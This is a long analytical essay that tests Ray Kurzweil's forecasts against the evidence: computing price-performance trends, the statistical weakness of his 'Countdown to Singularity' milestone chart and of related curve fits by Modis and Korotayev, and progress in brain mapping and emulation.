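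By Nordhaus's measure, the cost of computing fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but it hardly fell before 1945. By contrast, Kurzweil estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950. Nordhaus's statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, so Kurzweil's average may combine decades of slow progress with a jump at the end. The older data are poor, and Nordhaus considered the figures for only 12 of his pre-1940 devices reasonably reliable. But other evidence also suggests that the early machines offered little. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

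The investor Steve Jurvetson, who later extended Kurzweil's chart to 2016, wrote in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that depressions and world wars had made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. That claim is hard to reconcile with the break Nordhaus found in 1944. The military paid for many of the first electronic computers.

Nordhaus found that computing progressed rapidly after 1945 but did not steadily accelerate. The cost of computing halved about every year and a half just after the war, about every three years between 1975 and 1985, and more than once a year in the following decade. Kurzweil published his formula near the end of that exceptionally fast period, and it projects further acceleration from that pace.

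The best statistical support for Kurzweil's curve comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied storage, communication and computing speed, each with and without accounting for cost, and kept only the machines that set a record when they appeared, which is a clearer rule than choosing famous ones. They rejected plain exponential growth in all six series because doubling times had shrunk.

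Nagy and colleagues then compared three kinds of faster growth: a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. The double exponential fit worst, but the results were too close to rank with confidence. The three curves nearly coincide over the historical data and diverge wildly afterwards, and Nagy and colleagues warned that a good fit to the past might not predict the future. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so they cover little of what happened next.

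Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. It compared ordinary processors' scores on standard programs with their release prices and found that progress slowed after 2005 and again after 2015. Progress was faster for graphics processors (GPUs) but also slowed after 2015. The GPU figures came from Epoch AI's dataset of 470 models. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fitted a single line to the same data and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used for machine learning.

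Epoch AI measured faster growth in speed per dollar for 2023 to 2025, at 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. This series covers 24 AI chips and gives more weight to those that buyers spent more on. Speed per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The table converts all these rates to doubling times.

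| Series | Period | Doubling time of speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil | About 2001 | 1 year |
| Nordhaus | Before 1945 | More than a century |
| Nordhaus | 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| Nordhaus | 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| Nordhaus | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
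| Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

The 21-year doubling time for ordinary processors is an average of four tests, and one of them skews it heavily. On the test with the fastest improvement, the doubling time was about six years. Even so, the curve nearly flattens for a forecaster who kept plotting ordinary processors, and continues at a slower pace for one who switched to GPUs. Kurzweil can fairly count GPUs, because he always expected one technology to take over from another. But no series shows doubling times that kept shrinking after 2005, and the formula requires them to be under a year by now. This is strong evidence against the double exponential, though not against exponential growth.

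Kurzweil now describes the trend as a straight line rather than a curve. In a 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he called it "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph. He had also used the straight line in an undated essay, *Turing’s Prophecy*, where he wrote that computing speeds had doubled every 18 months for more than a century.

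The straight line would have been a much better forecast. Starting from the 2001 formula's value for 2000, a doubling every 18 months gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, while the formula itself gives 10¹⁶. In the interview, Kurzweil put the latest figure at 135 billion per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000.

### Clock speeds, Moore's law and the price of memory

Kurzweil explained in 2001 that computing power doubled every year in the 1990s because of two improvements. Every two years, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip, and the smaller circuits ran twice as fast. Together these quadrupled computing power every two years, which is the same as doubling it every year.

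The second part, the gain in clock speed, ended soon afterwards. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. When it broke down, clock speeds stalled because faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only with work that can be divided among them. Without the gain in clock speed, Kurzweil's reasoning gives a doubling every two years, close to what Epoch AI found for machine-learning GPUs.

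The slowdown affected graphics and AI chips less because neural networks divide easily into operations that a chip can do at the same time. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. Progress had slowed and become much more expensive by then, so the date was a fair guess about when it would get difficult. But transistor counts kept rising after 2019, and the gate that switches a transistor on and off is still dozens of atoms long.

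Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to come next, and predicted them again in *Accelerating Intelligence* (2002). Stacking has gone furthest in flash memory, which now has hundreds of layers of cells. Processors are harder to stack because heat does not easily escape from the inner layers, so three-dimensional chips have not restored the 1990s pace of improvement.

Memory has also become a constraint. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, its capacity has grown only about half as fast as computing speed since the mid-2000s. By 2026 AI data centres were buying so much memory that it had become scarce, which made phones and computers more expensive. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and doesn't cover the shortage. Shortages usually pass once manufacturers build more factories, so this one is weak evidence about the trend over decades. But it shows how a $1,000 machine can fall behind a forecast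 even while processors improve.

### Kurzweil's changing estimate of the brain

The forecast that $1,000 would buy a human brain's computing power by 2023 also depends on how much computing the brain does. Kurzweil called his 2001 estimate, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, conservatively high.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil halved his estimate for a human brain to 10¹⁶ operations per second. AI Impacts reported the book's total for all living human brains as 10²⁶, which is 10¹⁶ each for the 10 billion people he had assumed in 2001. The lower estimate made little difference, but the book also used a much slower price curve. Kurzweil now expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s, while his 2001 formula gives 3 × 10¹⁸ for 2030 and more than 10¹⁹ for 2032.

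Kurzweil made the larger change in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he treated 10¹⁶ as an upper bound and put the brain's likely maximum at about 10¹⁴, partly because neurons fire far less often than he had assumed. In the *Science Friday* interview, he said that matching a human would take "about a trillion" calculations per second, or 10¹², and that he expected this in 2029. Taken literally, that figure doesn't fit the 2029 date, since by his own numbers about $7 would have bought that much computing power in 2023. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, which is 10¹⁵ for $1,000 and would fit a date in the late 2020s.

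Kurzweil's own figures show that $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2023. That is about 150 times less than his 2001 estimate for the brain and 75 times less than his 2005 one. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve both gaps. His forecast came true on time only under the 2024 estimate, which is about a hundred times lower than the earlier ones.

There are good reasons to lower the brain estimate. Neurons fire less often, on average, than the 200 times a second Kurzweil assumed in 2001. Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by a different method in 1998, and Open Philanthropy's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ includes both that estimate and Kurzweil's 2001 figure. But the lower estimate doesn't correct the 2001 calculation. With a brain of 10¹⁴, the formula would have put the $1,000 machine in 2016. Kurzweil overestimated both the brain and the growth of computing, and the two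 errors largely cancelled out.

If the original estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second is right, $1,000 in 2000 dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2036, counting 8-bit operations and using Epoch AI's latest rate of improvement. For 32-bit operations, at the slower rate that Epoch AI found for GPUs in general, the date is about 2044.

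## The chart of evolutionary and technological milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence that his law holds beyond computing is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). It has 22 entries, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time to the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from more than two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

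Kurzweil read the line as evidence of continual acceleration over billions of years. Critics reply that he chose the events, and that any choice of twenty or so events from such a long history will give much the same line. Judging by the chart's data, the critics seem largely right. The table gives the seven oldest entries, from *Countdown to Singularity (Log and Linear)* (inspired12, 2015), a copy of the data posted on GitHub. The last column divides each gap by the event's age.

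| Event | Years ago | Years to next event | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 65% |
| Complex cells, multicellular organisms | 1.3 billion | 750 million | 58% |
| Cambrian explosion (animal body plans) | 550 million | 220 million | 40% |
| Reptiles | 330 million | 135 million | 41% |
| Mammals | 195 million | 113.5 million | 58% |
| Primates | 81.5 million | 49 million | 60% |
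| Apes | 32.5 million | 25.5 million | 78% |

The line is straight because this share stays roughly the same from one event to the next.

### Why the points form a line

Imagine a history with no acceleration at all, in which one important thing happens every year for 3.5 billion years. A historian can't list everything, so she picks the events of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 years ago and keeps tripling. Only 21 events take her back 3.5 billion years. On her list, the event of 27 years ago comes next after the event of 81 years ago. The gap is 54 years, two thirds of 81. Every other gap is also two thirds of the event's age, so her chart is a perfect straight line:

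log(gap) = log(age) + log(2/3)

More generally, if each event is k times as old as the next, the gap after each event is 1 − 1/k of that event's age. Changing k only moves the line up or down.

The milestones don't have to be chosen this neatly. The gap between one event and the next can never be longer than the first event's age, because the next event must also come before the present. The gap can be much shorter only if the list has another event soon afterwards. For example, the gap after an event 100 million years ago is a tenth of the event's age if the next event was 90 million years ago. A list that runs from the first cells to the computer in about twenty entries has room for few such pairs.

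People know more about the recent past and care more about it, so they list more milestones from it without meaning to. Kurzweil's chart has separate entries for printing and the Industrial Revolution, which were about three centuries apart, but nobody could distinguish two events that close together in the Cambrian period.

A list made this way also converges on the year it was made. In 1900, a historian could have listed the printing press (about 1450), Watt's steam engine (1769), the telegraph (1837), the telephone (1876) and radio (1896). The gaps between them are 319, 68, 39 and 20 years, each between 52% and 83% of the earlier event's age in 1900. The gaps seem to shrink towards zero at about 1900.

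Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blog post largely sympathetic to Kurzweil, complained that his chart stopped about thirty years before the present. The post extended the line to the previous month and found that revolutionary inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on this kind of chart is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't include the future. He wrote that the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He is right about the scale, but this also means that the chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", doesn't give 2045 or any other date for the singularity.

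The chart also does not support Kurzweil's estimate that the pace of change doubles every decade. Along the chart's line, the pace doubles whenever the time before the present halves. Starting a century ago, the pace took 50 years to double. It doubled in a decade only between 20 and 10 years ago, and someone drawing the chart in 1900 would have found the same doubling in the 1880s.

### Which events count

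The biologist P. Z. Myers, who criticised Kurzweil in several posts on his blog *Pharyngula*, objected to the biological half of the chart. Eight of the 22 entries are groups that include people or their ancestors: reptiles, mammals, primates, apes, hominids, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so for the first few billion years of the chart, milestones would appear as quickly for cows as for primates. A cow's list might include mammals, hoofed mammals, ruminants and the cattle family. From mammals onward, each group in such a list contains the next, so the entries get closer to the present whichever living species the list leads to.

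Kurzweil could answer that he was tracing the only one of these lineages that went on to build computers. This is a good reason to follow human ancestors, but the narrowing sequence still comes from the way biologists classify living things and doesn't show that evolution worked faster on apes than on cattle.

Anyone drawing such a chart can also combine or split events. Kurzweil combined the telephone, electricity and radio into one entry but listed the computer and the personal computer separately. He put "Art, early cities" before agriculture, although cities are usually dated after it. At about that point, the book's list of sources, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, includes a paper about a Stone Age hut in Israel.

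Modis, who compiled similar lists, combined the Big Bang, the first protons and the first atoms into one milestone, although atoms formed hundreds of thousands of years after the Big Bang. That gap is too small to see on a chart that measures time back from the present. Someone who measured time forward from the Big Bang would list these events separately and find the gaps between them growing. Korotayev (2024) describes a slowdown of this kind in the universe's first few billion years in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*.

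### The fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He wrote in the book that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events" and printed another chart combining 15 lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points scatter more but follow the same line. Kurzweil (2006) added that most of the people behind the lists had not been writing about acceleration. This is a serious reply because it shows that he didn't produce the line by choosing events himself to fit it.

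The lists came from Modis, who in 2002 wanted to measure how complexity had grown since the Big Bang. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics suspected bias, so he collected 12 lists from other sources and added one of his own, for a total of 302 dates. Kurzweil used these 13 lists, another by Richard Coren that a reviewer had recommended to Modis, and a summary that Modis published in 2003. Modis complained in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the summary was an average of the original 13 lists, so Kurzweil had counted the same evidence twice.

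The others overlap too. Two came from the same 1991 symposium in Los Angeles. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates. Modis added them, and also supplied the exact dates for the museum's list and the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Two more lists consist mostly of fossil primates and extinct relatives of humans, so they hardly represent views of the "major paradigm shifts in the history of the world", the phrase Kurzweil's caption uses. Only Sagan's of the twelve outside lists reached the 20th century, so Modis himself had to provide the recent milestones, which a forecast depends on most.

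Sagan's list shows how the format can affect the spacing of events. He compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which a day lasts about 40 million years and a second about 500 years. His list has one event every 40 million years between 570 and 210 million years ago, and one every 400 or 500 years between 4,800 and 500 years ago. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in the calendar box by box. Sagan's list is the longest, with 47 events, but they don't become more frequent within either period.

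Large errors in the dates also have little effect on the line. The museum's list has modern humans appearing 15,000 years ago, while Britannica's says 100,000. Changing the museum's date to 100,000 years ago raises the gap before the next event from 58% to 94% of the event's age, but the point stays close to the line because the axes cover about ten powers of ten.

Averaging even fifteen independent lists would cancel out only the errors that differ between authors. If everybody knows the recent past better than the distant past, every list will be denser towards the present, and so will the average. Modis's processing strengthened this effect. He sorted the 302 dates into periods that grow logarithmically into the past, and chose their lengths so that each period contained one cluster of events. The clusters became 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil also charted as a version of the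 data with the noise removed. On average, each milestone is about 2.1 times as old as the next, which makes the series very nearly the historian's tripling exercise with a smaller multiplier.

Change may well have accelerated all the same. People made much the same stone hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years, and no later tool design has lasted as long. But the chart can't show how much the pace of change has increased, or whether it is still increasing.

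### Modis's S-curve

Modis drew almost the opposite conclusion from these milestones. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the complexity added is inversely proportional to that time. The results are strange. The origin of life came two billion years before the next milestone, while the milestone that combines DNA's structure, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the Internet. By Modis's measure, that combined milestone added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

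Modis then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the results. The S-curve fit better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and put the fastest change at about 1990. He also inferred that the universe was about halfway through its life.

The evidence for a slowdown depends heavily on the last gap. The final three gaps on Modis's list are 125, 50 and 45 years. If the gaps had kept shrinking at the earlier rate, the last would have been about 25 years. But Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer, which falls within that 45-year gap. Adding it to Modis's list would split the gap in two and eliminate the slowdown. Modis also had only one source for each of the newest milestones, so he assigned their margins of error "arbitrarily". By 2006 he thought the fits were too uncertain to take seriously.

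Still, Modis gave dates, which makes his forecasts easier to check than the chart itself.

| Forecast | Coming milestones | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from 1995 | 2008, 2015, 2018, then ever closer together | Modis counted none of the three |
| S-curve (2002) | About 2038, 2083 and 2152 | AI came first, in 2023 by Modis's count |
| S-curve with a later peak (2006) | One every six months by about 2020, then fewer | Did not happen |
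| S-curve, from 1995 | About 2033 | AI came ten years earlier |
| Revised curve (2023 and 2025) | About 2050 to 2052 | Still open |

The exponential plainly failed, since it implied a milestone every few days by about 2020. Its first three dates are harder to judge, because someone more generous than Modis could count the smartphone, gene editing and deep learning as milestones. In his twenty-year update, Modis suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

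Modis's own milestones also count against the 1990 peak. The gap between the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023 is 28 years, well below the previous gap of 45, so milestones were still getting closer together. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) put AI at the start of the decline and expected it to contribute somewhat less than the Internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) rated the two as comparable and put the peak "around our times". His estimate of the peak is therefore about thirty years later than in his 2002 paper, much as a list of milestones converges on the year it is compiled.

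### Korotayev's singularity in 2029

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted a different curve to Modis's canonical milestones in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

According to this formula, the wait for the next milestone is always just under half of the time left until 2029, when the rate of milestones becomes infinite. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in the same year. The curve fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

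The fit is less impressive than it looks because the data span about eight powers of ten, so even large errors in single points barely affect it. If the gap after each milestone were a random share of the milestone's age, from a third to nine tenths, R² would still be about 0.997. The predicted date depends on a handful of recent milestones. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2000 changes its distance from the invention of writing by only 0.6%, so billions of years of earlier data barely help determine which year is right.

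Korotayev had a better argument from independent lists than Kurzweil did. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of turning points at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of his work. Panov used 30 sources, mostly Russian, none of which Modis had used. The lists differ a good deal, yet the same kind of formula fits Panov's equally well and gives a singularity in 2027. Korotayev had distrusted both men's choices of events and dates until he saw this agreement.

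The agreement rules out copying, but both men looked back from around 2000 and tried to cover billions of years in 20 to 30 events, so they shared the bias that produces the line. Panov's own calculation, first made in 2003, put the singularity in 2004.

Taken literally, Korotayev's formula implies between five and six milestones from 1995 to December 2026, with the rate now at about one a year. Modis counts only one in the whole period. But Korotayev did not expect the formula to hold. He read the formula's singularity date as a sign that the acceleration was near its end, and thought a slowdown had begun some decades earlier.

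In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that world population since the time of Christ had followed a curve that would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population is much better evidence for such a curve than a list of milestones, because someone has to judge which events are important enough to list. Population departed from the curve in the early 1970s. The formula gives about 31 billion people for 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion, and a little over 8 billion people were alive on the predicted date.

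Korotayev expects technology to follow population because more people means more inventors and, in the past, better technology supported more people. Modis also links the two, putting the peak in population growth 25 years before the peak in complexity, which is about how long a person takes to start contributing much. Both arguments assume that people will keep doing the inventing. If machines take over much of that work, as Kurzweil expects, slower population growth would not necessarily slow technological progress.

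## Kurzweil's forecast that brain research would supply the software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. The machine would also need the "software of intelligence", by which he meant how its resources are organised and what they contain. He thought the most compelling way to get this software was to copy the brain's design. Neuroscientists would scan the brain in ever finer detail and work out the methods each region uses, and engineers would build those methods into machines. He expected this to happen in the 2020s, in time for a computer to pass the Turing test in 2029.

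### Scans, data and models

Kurzweil thought engineers could learn the brain's methods without recording every connection. A region may contain billions of neurons, but they come in a limited number of types and their wiring repeats. His favourite example was a program by the hearing researcher Lloyd Watts, who had combined studies of neuron types with data on how they connect. It processed sound along five parallel paths, modelled on those in the brain, and could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil cited Moravec's view that such programs need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

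According to the argument AI Impacts pieced together from Kurzweil's 2005 book, the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, and so was the size of the databases of scans and models. Researchers were also turning new data into working models soon after they got it. On this argument, understanding of the brain was therefore growing exponentially too, and would be ready when the hardware was.

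The last step doesn't follow. AI Impacts pointed out that Kurzweil never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware, so it might be fast but still too slow. He also treated data as understanding. When a critic wrote that better scans had not vastly increased knowledge of the brain, Kurzweil replied in a letter to *Commentary* magazine that this was inconsistent with the yearly doubling of information about its structure and function. But both can be true if most of the new information is hard to interpret.

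The yearly doubling also failed for scanners that work from outside the skull. In 2005 functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, could distinguish points about a millimetre apart. Kurzweil measured resolution by volume, so 20 doublings by 2025 would have multiplied the number of points in a given volume by a million and reduced the distance between them to a hundredth of a millimetre, about the size of a neuron's body. The best functional scans of people now reach about 0.4 millimetres, which is only four doublings. Even on Kurzweil's schedule, these scanners would not have picked out single synapses until about 2045.

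### Nanobots

Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain from inside. Billions of robots the size of blood cells or smaller would travel through its capillaries, record the neurons they passed and send the data to one another and to outside computers over a wireless network. In the 2001 essay he expected these "nanobots" by about 2030, and in the 2005 book he moved the date up to the 2020s. He argued that the basic scanning, computing and communication methods already existed, that the only remaining obstacles were size and cost, and that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade.

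He also considered the blood-brain barrier, the tightly packed lining that stops most substances in the blood from entering the brain. A nanobot might stay in the capillary and reach neurons by pushing a very thin arm through the wall, since almost every neuron is within about 50 micrometres of a capillary.

Nobody has built anything close to this. In December 2025 engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced robots that can swim, sense temperature and run simple programs. They measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, while a red blood cell is about 8 micrometres across. At Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage, shortening them to the length of a blood cell would take another two decades. They also run on light, which would be hard to supply deep inside a head.

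### The genome argument

If the brain's design is enormously complicated, better scans might not help much. Kurzweil argued that it can't be, because the genome that specifies it is small. In 2001 he estimated that the brain's initial design takes up about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. By 2010 he had a lower figure:

1. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, which carry two bits each, or about 800 million bytes in all.
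2. Much of it is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Myers read a news report of this calculation and attacked it the same year in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, not the brain's design, and that the brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated would take about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's compressed code. Researchers learned what RHEB does by experiment, and its function makes sense only as part of a complicated signaling system with several other proteins. A program that built a brain from the genome would have to simulate all of these interactions.

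Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and had been answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also said he had given researchers two decades to understand the brain's basic principles, not the one decade in the news report. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that the two men agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from its genome. They still disagreed about whether a small genome means a simple brain.

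Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compared the genome to a computer chip and argued that nobody would take the number of transistors on an Intel processor as a limit on the complexity of the programs and games it runs. But people write those programs separately and load them onto the chip. The closest equivalent in the brain is what a person learns, and Kurzweil had already said that contact with the world makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

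Kurzweil's argument is mostly sound as a claim about information. A description of a generic newborn brain needn't be much longer than a description of the genome, the contents of the first cell, the conditions in the womb and the laws of chemistry combined. But a short description may be very hard to find. A short program can print a million digits of pi, yet the digits look random, and someone who saw only a page from the middle would have great trouble working out the program. Neuroscientists are in a similar position because they study the finished brain, so the size of the genome is a poor guide to how long their work will take.

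Myers's better objection was that Kurzweil never estimated how much neuroscientists knew, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning it, so he had no basis for choosing twenty years over five or fifty. Skepticblog added that the term "basic functions" of the brain is vague enough for someone to declare success at any point.

One of the obstacles Myers listed was that nobody could predict from a protein's sequence how it folds. In 2020 DeepMind, a Google company, largely solved that problem for single proteins with AlphaFold, a neural network. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take the sequence of an unknown protein and work out everything the protein does.

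### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had funded a large brain research institute in Seattle. In 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, that the singularity was a very long way off. They accepted that computers might get fast enough, but doubted that software would keep up because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to get further. Kurzweil's forecast depends on faster progress, but this need slows it down. Progress is also irregular, because important discoveries arrive unpredictably and can overturn what researchers thought they had settled.

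AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) identifies three possible sources of software in the argument: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Copying a brain would still require understanding it, since even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave. Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too.

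Kurzweil replied, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, that he had never proposed to simulate a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding it. Researchers would study how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI." He also repeated the genome argument, which he thought ruled out a brain in which every circuit is different.

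Robin Hanson, who runs the blog, took a third position. He expected the brain's higher-level organisation to take a long time to understand, so he thought emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) might come first. An engineer with good models of each kind of cell could copy the connections without knowing what the whole circuit does.

Like Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves lacked strong evidence. AI Impacts observed that they described progress as slow and the remaining distance as great but measured neither, so readers could not tell from their article whether brain science would advance far enough by 2045. More evidence is available now, fifteen years later.

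### How much of the brain researchers have mapped

The most detailed brain maps come from dead tissue. Microscopists cut it into thousands of very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This method has improved quickly, as Kurzweil expected.

| Brain or sample | Wiring mapped | Size |
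|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Fruit-fly larva | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons |
| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | More than 200,000 cells and 500 million connections |
| Whole mouse brain | Not yet | 70 million neurons |
| Human brain | Not yet | 86 billion neurons |

Kurzweil's 2001 essay forecast complete maps of every relevant feature of every neuron, connection and synapse in the human brain by the third decade of the century. The largest brain with a complete wiring diagram, the adult fly's, has about 1/600,000 as many neurons as a human brain. From the worm to the adult fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years on average. Reaching a human brain would take another 19 doublings. The average includes a big recent jump, so it is a poor guide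 to the future, but even a doubling every year from 2024 would not produce a human map until 2043.

Cost is another obstacle. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust put the work of mapping a mouse brain at about five years, with twenty electron microscopes running continuously. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. At the same price per neuron, imaging a human brain would cost about $250–370 billion. Better tracing software could sharply cut the cost of checking but would not speed up the microscopes.

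A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Biologists have had the worm's diagram for forty years and still have no convincing digital worm. Researchers have had more success with the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model of nearly the whole fly brain, in which every neuron followed the same basic rule and only the connections differed. By stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, they predicted which other neurons would make the fly feed, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. This supports Kurzweil's claim that models follow soon after data, at least for simple reflexes in a small brain.

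Attempts to start with bigger brains went badly. The neuroscientist Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate rodent brain tissue, and in 2009 he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union then funded the related Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. It ran for roughly a decade and ended in 2023 without producing a simulated human brain. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), a review of twenty years of work in the field, Blue Brain advanced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

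*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It finds that the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Nobody has recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. Faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is a few decades away.

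Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth than Kurzweil about the brain itself. Kurzweil could fairly say that he needed the brain's principles and not a full map, but neuroscientists still don't agree on what the cortex's repeating circuits compute, and those were the circuits he most wanted to copy.

### Where the software came from

The AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks, which owe the brain a basic idea and not much more. A network consists of simple units. Each takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable "weights", adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

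output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is another adjustable number and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Neural networks drew on brain research that didn't require the scans Kurzweil was waiting for. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a forerunner of this unit in 1943 as a simplified neuron. Networks for recognising images also borrowed from experiments of the 1950s and 1960s that used electrodes to find out what single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to.

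The weights start out random, and training sets them. To train a language model, engineers feed it a passage of text and have it predict the next word or part of a word. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the computer adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many billions of predictions, the weights contain a great deal of grammar, facts and reasoning. Brains probably don't learn this way, as Kurzweil pointed out in 2005, because they seem to lack the backward connections that the procedure needs. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, modern AI designs remain fundamentally different from brains, despite the similar terminology.

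This counts against Allen and Greaves's claim that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Engineers have built systems that converse, write programs and prove theorems without understanding in much detail how either people or the systems do these things. The complexity brake may well apply to explaining intelligence, but it has not stopped people from training machines that have a good deal of intelligence.

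It also counts partly against Kurzweil. Brain research was his main reason for expecting the software by the late 2020s, but it contributed little of what he expected. Even if the software arrives on time, that will not show that his argument about scanning was right. His defence that he only wanted "biologically inspired methods" is weak, because almost any neural network would qualify.

Besides brain scans, Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes another route to human-level machines, in which engineers would train massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He had believed in neural networks since the 1960s, when computers were too slow to test them properly, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and then to read "all of the world's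 literature". He also noted that machines could copy in seconds what another machine had learned, as his company's customers already did with trained speech-recognition software.

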